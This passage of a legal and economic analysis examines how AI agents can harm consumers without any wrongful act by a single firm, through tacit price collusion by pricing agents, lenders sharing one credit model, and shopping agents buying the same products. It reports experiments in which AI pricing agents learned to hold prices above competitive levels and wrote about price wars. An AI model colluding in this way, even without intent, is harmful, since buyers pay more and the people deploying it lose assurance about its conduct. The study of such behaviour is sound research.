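Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated such a market with informed traders that learn by trial and error. The traders learned to hold back and earned more than competition would allow, without agreement, communication or intent. They reached this result in two ways:

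- **Price triggers.** When random trading is low and many other investors pay little attention to information, an unexpected price move suggests that a rival has traded too much. The traders respond by trading aggressively for a while, which punishes the rival.
- **Shared learning bias.** In other conditions, a trader that buys heavily and loses money through bad luck marks the strategy down and rarely tries it again. All the traders learn in the same way, so they all become too cautious.

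The second mechanism also made the Q-learning investors in the mutual fund experiment too cautious. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), this mechanism persists even in efficient markets, and the traders' caution makes prices less informative and the market less liquid.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects that collusion means having a secret agreement, so collusion without an agreement or intent makes no sense. Section 1 takes roughly the same approach, but his objection is more about the word than the harm, since other investors get worse prices with or without an agreement. Market-abuse law offers little help, because every order is genuine.

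### How far the results carry over

Small changes in the set-up can undo the effect. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller. It tested every pairing of seven standard learning programs, including each program with a copy of itself. One program kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself. But of the 21 pairings without that program, 20 ended at competitive prices after ten million periods.

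Language models in the same study kept prices high when they saw the full price history and chose a new price every period. Models competing against each other moved towards competitive prices when they received only summaries and revised their strategy every 25 periods. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its prompt would miss much of what determines the price.

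Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when sellers differ. Their agents ran on DeepSeek's R1, and "patient" agents had instructions to care about profits over a long period:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
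| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The petrol station example shows why more sellers usually means lower prices. If five stations shared the same total profit, each would earn $400 a day at the high price and $240 at the low one. A station that undercut the rest might still earn $1,500. Each station would therefore keep the high price only if it valued a dollar tomorrow at more than 87 cents today, compared with 56 cents when there were two stations. Theory does not explain why three agents charged more than two, so the individual percentages may not be very reliable.

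The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. An early version of the study estimated that margins rose by about 9% at stations with local competitors. There was no such rise at stations without competitors, and where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. The increase took about a year to appear, which would fit programs that gradually learn not to undercut rivals.

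This is good evidence that pricing software can raise prices outside the laboratory, but it does not show how. Competing stations may have bought the same product from the same supplier, in which case their software may not have learned independently. There is almost no field evidence yet on pricing by language models. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools, but that doesn't show whether their prices are too high.

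### Rivals that share a pricing service

A shared supplier makes a legal case easier because there are contracts to examine, and possibly an exchange of confidential data. Under the usual theory, called "hub and spoke", each seller has a contract with the supplier at the hub, and the claimant must also prove an agreement among the sellers.

The largest US case concerned RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage used confidential data from competing landlords to align their rents. In a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' nonpublic data to set rents and to stop training its models on data from active leases, although it may train on data at least a year old. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, RealPage also had to accept a court-appointed monitor and help with the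 government's case against property managers. Rico (2025) reports that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). By July the court had entered a final judgment against LivCor, one of the landlords (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026). Commentators on opposite sides expect little to change. The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, tells landlords they can mostly carry on as before, while a critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* calls the deal a "green light" for algorithmic price-fixing. The settlement restricts the data RealPage may use, but it does not limit rents or stop a landlord's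 own agent from learning from advertised rents.

The main appeal ruling is *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip sued over software that recommended room prices. The hotels had adopted it one by one over about a decade, and its supplier advertised that hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations. The guests did not allege that the supplier shared one hotel's confidential data with another. They also dropped their appeal on the claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves, so the appeal concerned only each hotel's separate contract with the supplier.

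The court held that these contracts did not restrain competition between the hotels, even if prices rose afterwards. It compared the supplier to a market research firm that several hotels might hire, and said the law doesn't require a business to "turn a blind eye" to information because its competitors have it too. That comparison fits a report on guests' habits better than it fits software that tracks competitors' prices and may learn that undercutting them is unprofitable, because that changes the incentive to compete.

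The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, argued that the ruling wrongly exempts a whole category of agreements from the rule of reason. The Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case, and on 20 April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). In September 2025, another appeals court, the Third Circuit, heard arguments in a similar case about casino hotels in Atlantic City. It appears not to have ruled yet.

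*Gibson* leaves two questions open. The Ninth Circuit said its analysis might change if the supplier had shared the hotels' confidential information. It also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by handing binding pricing decisions to a third party. The second question matters more for AI agents, because they set prices themselves. But a station that runs its own agent may not have handed its pricing to a third party, so even a broad ruling might not cover it.

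EU law could reach a shared system more easily. In *Eturas* (2016), a Lithuanian booking platform told travel agencies that it would cap their discounts, and then did so. The Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they had distanced themselves from it. The agencies did not have to speak to one another, but the presumption still depended on a message that a court could say they had accepted, and the petrol stations' agents received no such message.

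### The state statutes

California's amendments to its competition law took effect on 1 January 2026 and apply to every industry. They make it illegal to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The term covers any methodology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price (Troutman Pepper Locke). The law has no exception for tools that use only public data (Alston & Bird, 2025). An earlier draft would have banned algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but legislators removed that ban (Morgan Lewis, 2025).

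The definition as written could cover two stations whose agents run on the same language model and read each other's prices. They would still not be liable, because the offence also requires a conspiracy. Mondaq (2025) therefore suggests that the statute may add little to the violations that already existed.

A second California offence, which requires no agreement, prohibits a user or distributor of a common pricing algorithm from coercing others to adopt its recommended price. The statute doesn't define coercion, but Alston & Bird read the legislative materials as aimed at people who penalise firms for rejecting a recommendation. A court would probably resist the argument that an agent coerces its rival by starting a price war, because the agent would be offering customers a lower price.

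California has also made it easier to start a case. In federal court, claimants generally have to plead facts that exclude the possibility that sellers acted independently, as Morgan Lewis explains. In California, they only have to plead facts that make a conspiracy plausible. More cases will therefore reach the stage where claimants can demand a seller's records, including an agent's logs. But claimants will still lose if the logs contain evidence only of independent learning.

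New York's 2025 statute covers only residential rents, as Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith note in *AB 325 and SB 763*. It treats a landlord as party to an unlawful agreement if the landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function", which broadly means collecting data from several landlords, processing it and recommending rents. The statute took effect in December 2025, and RealPage has challenged it in federal court on free-speech grounds. It comes closer than California's to covering software that learns independently, because a claimant need not prove an actual agreement. A court might even apply it to a landlord's own agent that collects advertised rents, though legislators wrote it with services like RealPage's in mind.

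### Remedies for pricing software

Some of the experiments suggest ways authorities could lower prices without proving an agreement. In Keppo and colleagues' tests, unequal access to data cut the overcharge from 22% to 7%, which supports restrictions on sharing data. But drivers need to see petrol prices to compare them, and rivals' agents can read any price that drivers can see. Keppo and colleagues also suggest that authorities encourage sellers to use different kinds of algorithm, and that merger reviews consider whether a deal would give sellers the same pricing objectives. Using different sizes of the same model would not be enough, since that pairing still produced a 21% overcharge.

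Online marketplaces can also give more prominent placement to sellers that cut prices, an option Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied in 2023. A price cut then wins more customers before competitors respond. This could work well against programs like Calvano's, but only if the marketplace wants lower prices and controls what customers see.

A regulator could also require certain instructions, since Keppo and colleagues found that agents respond to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. But Fish and colleagues found that innocent-looking changes in wording had large effects, which is a reason for caution. When they told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should have weakened the threat of a price war, prices hardly changed and the agents wrote about price wars more often. GPT-4 also told the researchers that it would not help a user collude, but such an assurance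 is no safeguard either.

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit certain pricing algorithms. An authority could test a program as Calvano and colleagues did, by feeding it a rival's price cut and watching its response. The authority would not have to prove an agreement or intent. But competitive sellers also match rivals' price cuts, so the test would have to distinguish ordinary matching from a response designed to make the cut unprofitable. A language model may also respond differently each time it is tested.

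The law could also slow sellers' reactions. If the second petrol station had to wait three days before responding, the first would gain $1,500 from cutting its price instead of $21, and only a price war of at least four days would wipe out the gain. But the rule would also delay price cuts that drivers want. Western Australia has had a milder version since 2001, which requires petrol stations to announce the next day's price and keep it for 24 hours. In *Learning to Coordinate* (2019), the economists David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that stations in Perth still learned to raise prices together over several years, with BP leading.

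## Consumers: unfair-practice rules and lawsuits when no single decision is wrongful

Competition law's main rule protects buyers only if sellers have agreed with one another. Consumer-protection law seems better suited to AI agents because it covers a firm that acted alone and meant no harm. Its weakness is that it nearly always judges one firm's conduct towards its own customers.

### Tests that look at effects

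These are the main rules in simplified form:

| Rule | Unlawful conduct |
|---|---|
| US FTC Act, unfairness test | A practice that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, which consumers cannot reasonably avoid and which benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh |
| US Consumer Financial Protection Act, enforced by the CFPB | Unfair practices (much the same test), deceptive ones, and abusive ones, such as taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's reasonable reliance on the firm |
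| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A practice that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the average consumer's decisions materially, or one that is misleading or aggressive |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Broadly the same as the EU rule |
| FCA Consumer Duty | Failing to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, for example by causing them foreseeable harm |

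These rules generally don't require proof that the firm intended harm. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company had given one customer the wrong date for the end of a billing period. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was a misleading practice even though the mistake was honest and affected only one customer.

The FTC has accepted since 1980 that a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury. A regulator can therefore add up the losses of many customers, but it has no similar way to add up the conduct of many firms, because it must identify a practice and the firm responsible for it.

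US courts have extended this a little. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held a company responsible for software that fraudsters used to write cheques on strangers' accounts. The company had not joined in the fraud, but the case depended on its own carelessness, because it had failed to check properly who controlled the accounts and the result was predictable.

### An applicant whom every lender refuses

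Suppose 100,000 people who would repay a loan apply to all three lenders in their region, and each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the lenders' mistakes are unrelated, all three refuse 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the applicants, or 100 people. If all three follow the same model, they refuse the same 10,000 people. Each lender's error rate is 10% in both cases, so an inspector who checked one lender at a time would notice no difference.

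*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this effect by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the example, this gives 10% / 0.1% = 100. In the paper's experiments with US census data, models that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for models adapted from a shared foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adjust for particular tasks) and depended on how the researchers adapted it. Three lenders that each adjust the same language model to their own records may therefore disagree about some applicants.

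A later study, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), examined commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. All the available systems misclassified some of the same inputs, and improving individual systems rarely helped with those inputs. Neither study examined real lenders, so the figure of 10,000 is a worst case rather than an estimate.

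A lender may still have good reason to buy the popular model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed two firms that each hire one candidate in turn. If both use the same algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If they use separate human evaluators, the second firm gets a fresh ranking of the remaining candidates, which may correct a mistake in the first firm's ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that an algorithm can be good enough for each firm to prefer it whatever the other does, yet leave the two firms with worse hires overall than if both had kept human evaluators.

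The result doesn't apply exactly to lending, because a lender can usually accept everyone who qualifies. In lending, the loss is that people who would have repaid get no loan. But if only one lender gives up the more accurate model, it will have more defaults, and much of the benefit will go to the applicants it accepts.

#### Whether the refusals are unfair

Being shut out of borrowing could well be a substantial injury under the FTC's test. (The FTC has no power over banks, but the CFPB and the banking agencies apply similar rules to them.) The most promising part of the test is the requirement that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, because it depends on what other firms do. Someone refused by one lender can normally avoid the injury by applying elsewhere, but not if every lender uses the same model.

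Causation is also easier to show here than in the sell-off by a thousand bondholders, where no single sale made a difference. This applicant would have got her loan if any one lender had accepted her, so each refusal made a difference.

But the claim would probably fail. A model that is more accurate overall reduces defaults, which can lower interest rates for other borrowers, and the test allows such benefits to outweigh the injury. Lenders also have no general duty to lend. If a refusal became unfair because rivals had made the same choice, a lender could break the law without changing anything, because its last competitor had bought the same model.

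The EU directive and the UK Act help less because they protect consumers from practices that distort their decisions, and nobody has misled or pressured this applicant. The Consumer Duty can require a lender to treat her properly when it turns her down, but not to give her the loan.

#### The US rule on disparate impact

Discrimination law may apply if a protected group, such as a racial minority, is overrepresented among the 10,000. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its effects. A lender generally has to show that such a policy serves a legitimate business need, and can still lose if a less harmful alternative would have met that need.

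The CFPB no longer accepts this doctrine for credit. Its final rule, published on 22 April 2026 and effective 21 July, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. The previous regulation had referred to an "effects test" since 1977. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), a critique by a consumer advocacy group, connects the change to an April 2025 executive order directing all federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact.

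Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already dropped the doctrine from its supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Three lenders that bought a model because it predicts defaults well would leave no such evidence.

Applicants can still sue and argue that the statute itself covers effects. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. Even if a court rejected the CFPB's rule, the statute would protect lenders that had followed the rule in good faith, which could rule out damages for refusals made before the ruling.

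Some other laws still cover the effects of a business's practices. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, including one that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The UK's Equality Act prohibits indirect discrimination that a business cannot justify.

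The loss of the doctrine matters for correlated refusals because the doctrine could have applied to each of the three lenders separately, without proof that they acted together. But it never protected people whose only common feature is an irregular income or a short credit history. A shared model could lead every lender to refuse them without raising any question of discrimination.

#### Challenging the shared source

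An applicant refused credit in the US is entitled to specific reasons, and Better Markets notes that the CFPB has told lenders they cannot simply blame the model. That helps if the reason is an error in her credit report, because she can dispute it with the credit bureau and have it corrected for every lender that uses that report. It helps less if the data are right and the model misjudges them, because three lenders using that model would each give her an accurate explanation of the same bad decision.

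EU data protection law goes a little further. In a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The agency must then comply with the limits on such decisions, which can include a right to human review. An applicant can therefore challenge the agency instead of each lender that uses its score. The ruling probably doesn't cover a model provider that licenses software to lenders but never scores applicants itself.

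### How buying agents concentrate demand

Shopping agents can also converge on the same products. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop and tested agents running on several AI models. They randomly varied each product's position on the page, price, rating, labels and number of reviews to see what made agents choose it.

In some product categories, an agent's purchases concentrated on a few items, and agents running on different models could have different favourites. All the models favoured the top row of the page, but not the same columns. The models also avoided products with a "sponsored" label and favoured those with the shop's own endorsement. A revised version of the study found that updating a model could sharply change the products' market shares. The researchers also had a seller's AI agent make small changes to product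 descriptions to appeal to the buying agents, and in some cases these changes gave the seller a much larger market share.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents acted for businesses and for customers looking for restaurants or home repairs. All the models tested tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. This bias concentrates customers at one business if it is always the fastest to reply, but spreads them out if a different business replies first each time.

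Both experiments used 2025 models in invented markets, and newer models may shop better. But they show that an agent's choice can depend on things its user doesn't care about, such as which column a product appears in, and that an update can redirect the purchases of everyone who relies on the same model.

### A million purchases of the same vacuum cleaner

Suppose a company's shopping agent has a million customers, each of whom has allowed it to spend up to $100 at a time without asking. An update makes the agent give too much weight to a shop's "top pick" badge. Over the next few months, every customer asks for a vacuum cleaner, and every agent buys the same $60 one. The vacuum works as described, but each customer could have bought one worth $20 more for the same price. Together they lose $20 million, but no customer loses enough to make an individual lawsuit worthwhile.

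#### Authorised payments

The rules on unauthorised payments don't help, because each customer gave the agent permission and the agent stayed within it. In the US, the rules might not apply even if the agent overspent. Under the official commentary on the federal rule for electronic transfers, a customer who gives someone access to her account is liable for that person's transfers, even those that exceed the permission, until she tells her bank to stop them.

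The commentary was written with people in mind, such as relatives and colleagues, and whether it applies to software is uncertain. When Representative Bill Foster raised the problem in June 2026, Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, replied that such questions were "just beginning to be investigated" (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026).

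A UK bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Since October 2024, customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer can usually get back up to £85,000. The vacuum cleaner purchases involved no fraud. They also involved no breach by the seller, which a customer would need to claim from her credit card company.

The FCA's *Mills Review* explains why agents fit these rules badly. The rules are designed for payments that a customer approves as they happen, but an agent may act weeks after the customer set its limits. The UK has no standard way for a bank to check whether such a payment fell within a permission that was still valid, and it has no register of companies that operate agents. A reliable record of permissions would settle many disputes about whether a payment was authorised, but it wouldn't help the vacuum cleaner customers, because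 it would show that they had agreed to the purchase.

Banks have focused on threats from outsiders. In September 2026, a group of banks warned that AI agents that shop for consumers could expose card details and outpace existing protections (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*).

#### If one company runs all the agents

Consumer law is more likely to cover this case because a single company made the update. If the company advertised that its agent finds the best product for the money, that claim may have become misleading, and the company's honest belief in it would generally not be a defence.

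In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed it. In one example close to this case, a service uses an agent to recommend the cheapest deals that match customers' preferences, but it keeps including deals that don't match. The CMA expects the business to have someone review the results regularly and to correct the agent quickly, especially if it deals with large numbers of people.

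A poor purchase is not automatically a breach, because professional diligence doesn't require the best possible choice every time. The company could say on the day of the update that it had tested the agent properly, but after three months and several thousand complaints, it would have to explain why it hadn't fixed the problem.

US enforcers take a similar view of who is responsible. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said in September 2026 that existing law applies to companies' agents and that talking about agents as if they were people is an attempt to avoid liability (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). In an unfairness case, the FTC would still have to show an injury that customers could not reasonably avoid. The company could argue that customers were free to approve each purchase themselves. The FTC could reply that people pay for an agent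 so that they don't have to check each purchase.

#### If the agents come from many companies

The case becomes much harder if the million customers are spread over 50 companies whose agents all run on one provider's model. Each company has 20,000 customers, who together lose $400,000. Each company may have tested the new version and found it better than the old one on most products. None can see that customers of the other 49 are buying the same vacuum cleaner.

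The model provider's update caused the change, but the provider made no promise to these customers about vacuum cleaners and may not know what the agents buy. The FTC could try to argue under *Neovi* that the provider contributed to a predictable injury.

The FTC's recent record suggests caution. Ferguson dissented in 2024 when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and the agency later cancelled the order under his leadership. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ferguson objected that the FTC was punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. That objection is weaker when an update changes what agents buy without anyone misusing them, but the FTC would still have to show that the provider's own conduct was unfair.

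### UK regulators on harm that spreads across firms

The CMA's guidance doesn't deal with this version of the case, because all its examples involve one business and its customers. A companion research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), raises the question of whether current protections are fit for purpose. Its main concerns are agents that steer people towards more profitable products, make costly errors, reproduce bias or are hard to leave for a rival service. Each of these problems can arise within one company. The paper also covers pricing agents that reduce competition without an agreement.

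The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which the CMA, the FCA and the UK's data protection and communications regulators coordinate, has gone further. Its discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) accepts that a network of agents can cause harm even if each agent appears harmless. The regulators are mainly worried about collusion and manipulation, but they also describe how one agent's mistake can pass through others until neither the customer nor the companies can tell who made it. They suggest better monitoring, and perhaps "transparency agents" that record the dealings between other agents.

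The regulators still maintain that existing law applies. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) sees an unresolved tension between this position and the unfamiliar harms in the paper. But the two are compatible if "apply" means only that every firm must obey the law. All 50 companies could obey it while their customers bought the same poor vacuum cleaner, so saying that the law applies leaves open whether it covers the combined harm.

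The four regulators have since turned to agents that consumers use themselves. Their joint statement of 30 October, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing frameworks apply to these agents. On 16 November, the regulators told ministers in the DRCF's *Joint Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026) what they expect of companies launching such products.

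The *Mills Review* describes the possible gap most explicitly. It warns that lenders using similar models could together withdraw from particular groups of customers, as in the case of the applicant whom everyone refuses. It treats this as a system-wide risk that may arise even though existing rules "continue to function as designed". It also accepts that the FCA and other regulators may lack the tools to address harm that spreads across firms, and suggests considering additional powers.

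According to the review, the Consumer Duty is also under strain. A firm can show fairly easily that a customer understood a decision she made with an AI tool's help, but it is much harder to show that she understood thousands of small decisions an agent made over a year based on a single consent. The customer may also lose money before she notices anything wrong.

Many agents may fall outside the duty. According to the review, about 26% of UK consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few realise that the formal routes to compensation won't apply.

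The review doesn't settle who should pay when an agent causes a loss. It predicts that if a financial firm can't tell who is liable for another company's agent, it will ask the customer to confirm each step. These confirmations would be inconvenient, but they would also make it harder for many agents to act together before anyone notices.

### Why private lawsuits struggle

Negligence is the obvious claim for someone who has no contract with the company at fault. The claimant must show that the company breached a duty, that the breach caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

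Foreseeability may be less of an obstacle than much of the literature suggests, because courts generally ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact details. After the experiments and official warnings of the past two years, a company could hardly claim to be surprised that agents on the same model might act alike, even if nobody could have guessed that they would all buy one particular vacuum cleaner. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst, cited by Reed and colleagues, argues that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system can be explained. His argument is persuasive for a strange one-off mistake, but less so for agents acting alike.

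The law may also discourage companies from studying the risks their AI poses. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that monitors its AI closely collects evidence that it knew of a risk, while one that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. A company that studied how its agents behave alongside many others would be doing what regulators want, but its findings might help a future claimant.

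Causation is a bigger problem when many people contribute to a loss. Courts normally ask whether the loss would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and the pension fund in the bond sell-off fails that test against each of the thousand sellers. Courts do make exceptions. For example, if two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough, neither can escape liability by blaming the other. But unlike the people who started the fires, the bond sellers weren't careless.

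#### Purely financial loss

The refused applicant, the vacuum cleaner customers and the pension fund have lost money without suffering injury or property damage. Courts in England and most of the US are reluctant to compensate this kind of loss in negligence claims.

The classic English example is *Spartan Steel* (1973), in which contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover the £1,767 in profit it lost on metal it couldn't melt while the power was off. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo expressed the worry behind such limits in 1931, warning of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A market crash fits that description, since almost anyone who traded that day could claim.

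The main ways around this rule depend on a relationship between the two sides. A company may owe someone damages for a financial loss if it took on responsibility for giving them careful advice or broke a contract with them. In the UK, a business that supplies a service to consumers must use reasonable care and skill, and the vacuum cleaner customers could rely on this duty in a claim against the company that sold them the agent. They couldn't use it against the model provider, because they have no contract with it. The pension fund has no contract with any of the sellers' agent companies either.

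Even a good contract claim may not be worth bringing for $20. US companies often require customers to go to arbitration one by one, and in English law only competition cases allow class actions that automatically include everyone affected. A regulator that can order companies to pay may be the only realistic route to compensation.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of fault. It covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial loss. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate AI liability proposal that would have made it easier to prove a causal link between a company's fault and an AI system's output.

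### Whether many contributors could share the bill

Courts have sometimes helped claimants who can't prove which defendant harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and a pellet hit a man in the eye. He couldn't say whose gun it came from, so the California Supreme Court made both hunters liable unless one could prove he had missed.

The same court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). About 200 companies had made DES, a drug given to pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters. Decades later, most daughters couldn't find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court allowed a claimant to sue makers with a substantial share of the market. Each maker had to pay in proportion to its share unless it could show that it hadn't supplied the claimant's mother. Courts have rarely applied this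 approach to other products.

If the pension fund lost $5 million in the bond sell-off and each of the thousand investors made an equal share of the sales, each would owe $5,000 under the *Sindell* rule. But that rule was made for a claimant who couldn't identify whose pills had harmed her, and she still had to show that the drug was defective. In the sell-off, trading records would identify all thousand sellers, but none of them did anything wrong.

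Market-share liability would be more useful against model providers. Suppose a court found that three of them had carelessly released models that overreact to bad news, and that agents running on those models made 50%, 30% and 20% of the sales. The fund couldn't show which sale had cost it money, but the court could order the providers to pay $2.5 million, $1.5 million and $1 million. The fund would first have to overcome the rule against recovering purely financial loss and prove that the models were faulty. They would not be faulty if the bad news was true and selling was sensible.

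An older doctrine comes closer to covering correlated behaviour because it deals with acts that are harmless individually. In *Thorpe v. Brumfitt* (1873), an English judge observed that one wheelbarrow left on a path may bother nobody, but a hundred may be a serious inconvenience. He thought a court could stop each owner. In *Lambton v. Mellish* (1894), another judge applied this to two fairground operators whose organs were disturbing a neighbour. Each was responsible for the combined noise if he knew what the other was doing.

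These cases show that the common law can hold people responsible for a harm that only their combined acts produce. But they belong to the law of nuisance, which protects the use of land and rights of way, and courts have not extended them to trading losses. The condition about knowledge would also be hard to meet, because an investor doesn't know what other people's agents are about to sell, whereas an organ owner can hear his neighbour's organ.

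### The view that courts will hold deployers responsible

Better Markets predicts that deployers will face something close to strict liability, and the CMA's comparison with employees and Ferguson's comments lend this some support. Courts can also make the evidence easier to get. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that its model had a 90% error rate, and the court ordered the company to give them access to the algorithm.

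This view is convincing where a customer can identify a promise or duty that the deployer broke. It would probably be enough for the vacuum cleaner customers if one company ran all the agents, at least after the complaints had started. It helps the applicant whom all three lenders refused much less. She knows who decided and can treat each model's decision as the lender's own, but a lender that had refused her without using a model would have owed her nothing. Better Markets also recognises this limit and calls the problem of everyone's agents moving at once harder and unsolved.

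Courts could narrow the gap by expecting more care from each company. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most other tugs had no radios either, but the court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could similarly decide that each of the 50 shopping companies should have tried the update on a few hundred customers before giving it to all 20,000. The customers would then have a breach to sue over, but only if a small trial would have revealed the problem.

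## Powers that regulators can use without finding a breach

Lawsuits over correlated behaviour usually fail because nobody did anything wrong, but that alone doesn't prove the law has a gap. People have always acted in herds without breaking the law, and governments have mostly responded with regulation instead of blame. In March 1933, when frightened depositors were rushing to withdraw their money from American banks, President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for about a week, and Congress created federal deposit insurance later that year. Neither measure required proof that any depositor had misbehaved. A sceptic can argue that the law can treat herds of AI agents the same way.

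Pointing to these powers is a better reply than predicting that courts will hold deployers responsible, because it allows for the possibility that nobody is at fault. The best precedent is the stock market crash of 1987, when computers calculated much of the selling.

### The crash of 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall. Many pension funds were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling share-index futures as the market falls. The further prices fell, the more futures its users had to sell to follow the formula.

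A presidential task force led by the investment banker Nicholas Brady reported in January 1988 that these strategies covered $60–90 billion of shares. The market had already fallen about 10% in the three trading days before the crash. Under the usual formulas, the funds should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion, so they began Monday with a backlog of at least $8 billion. That day they sold futures equivalent to another $4 billion of shares, which was more than 40% of futures trading excluding the exchange's own floor traders.

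Selling to protect a pension was lawful, and the managers did not need an agreement to act alike because their formulas were similar. The task force recommended circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move by more than a set amount. US exchanges introduced them in October 1988. Economists still disagree about how much portfolio insurance contributed to the fall, since shares also dropped steeply in countries where few investors used it. The exchanges could act without settling that question because a circuit breaker responds to a fall in prices whatever its cause.

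AI agents would be harder to prepare for. Anyone who knew the formulas and the sums invested could have estimated the backlog before Monday, and three firms made most of the funds' futures sales. An AI agent's reaction to news follows no published formula, and the agents may belong to thousands of different households. The safeguards of 1988 also came too late for the investors of 1987, and a similar response to AI agents would not help people caught in the first crash of a new kind.

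### Who can do what

These are the main powers that authorities can use even if everyone has obeyed the law:

| Power | Who holds it | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halts | Exchanges, under rules approved by the SEC | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | A 15-minute halt at 7% and 13% if before 3:25 p.m.; at 20%, trading ends for the day |
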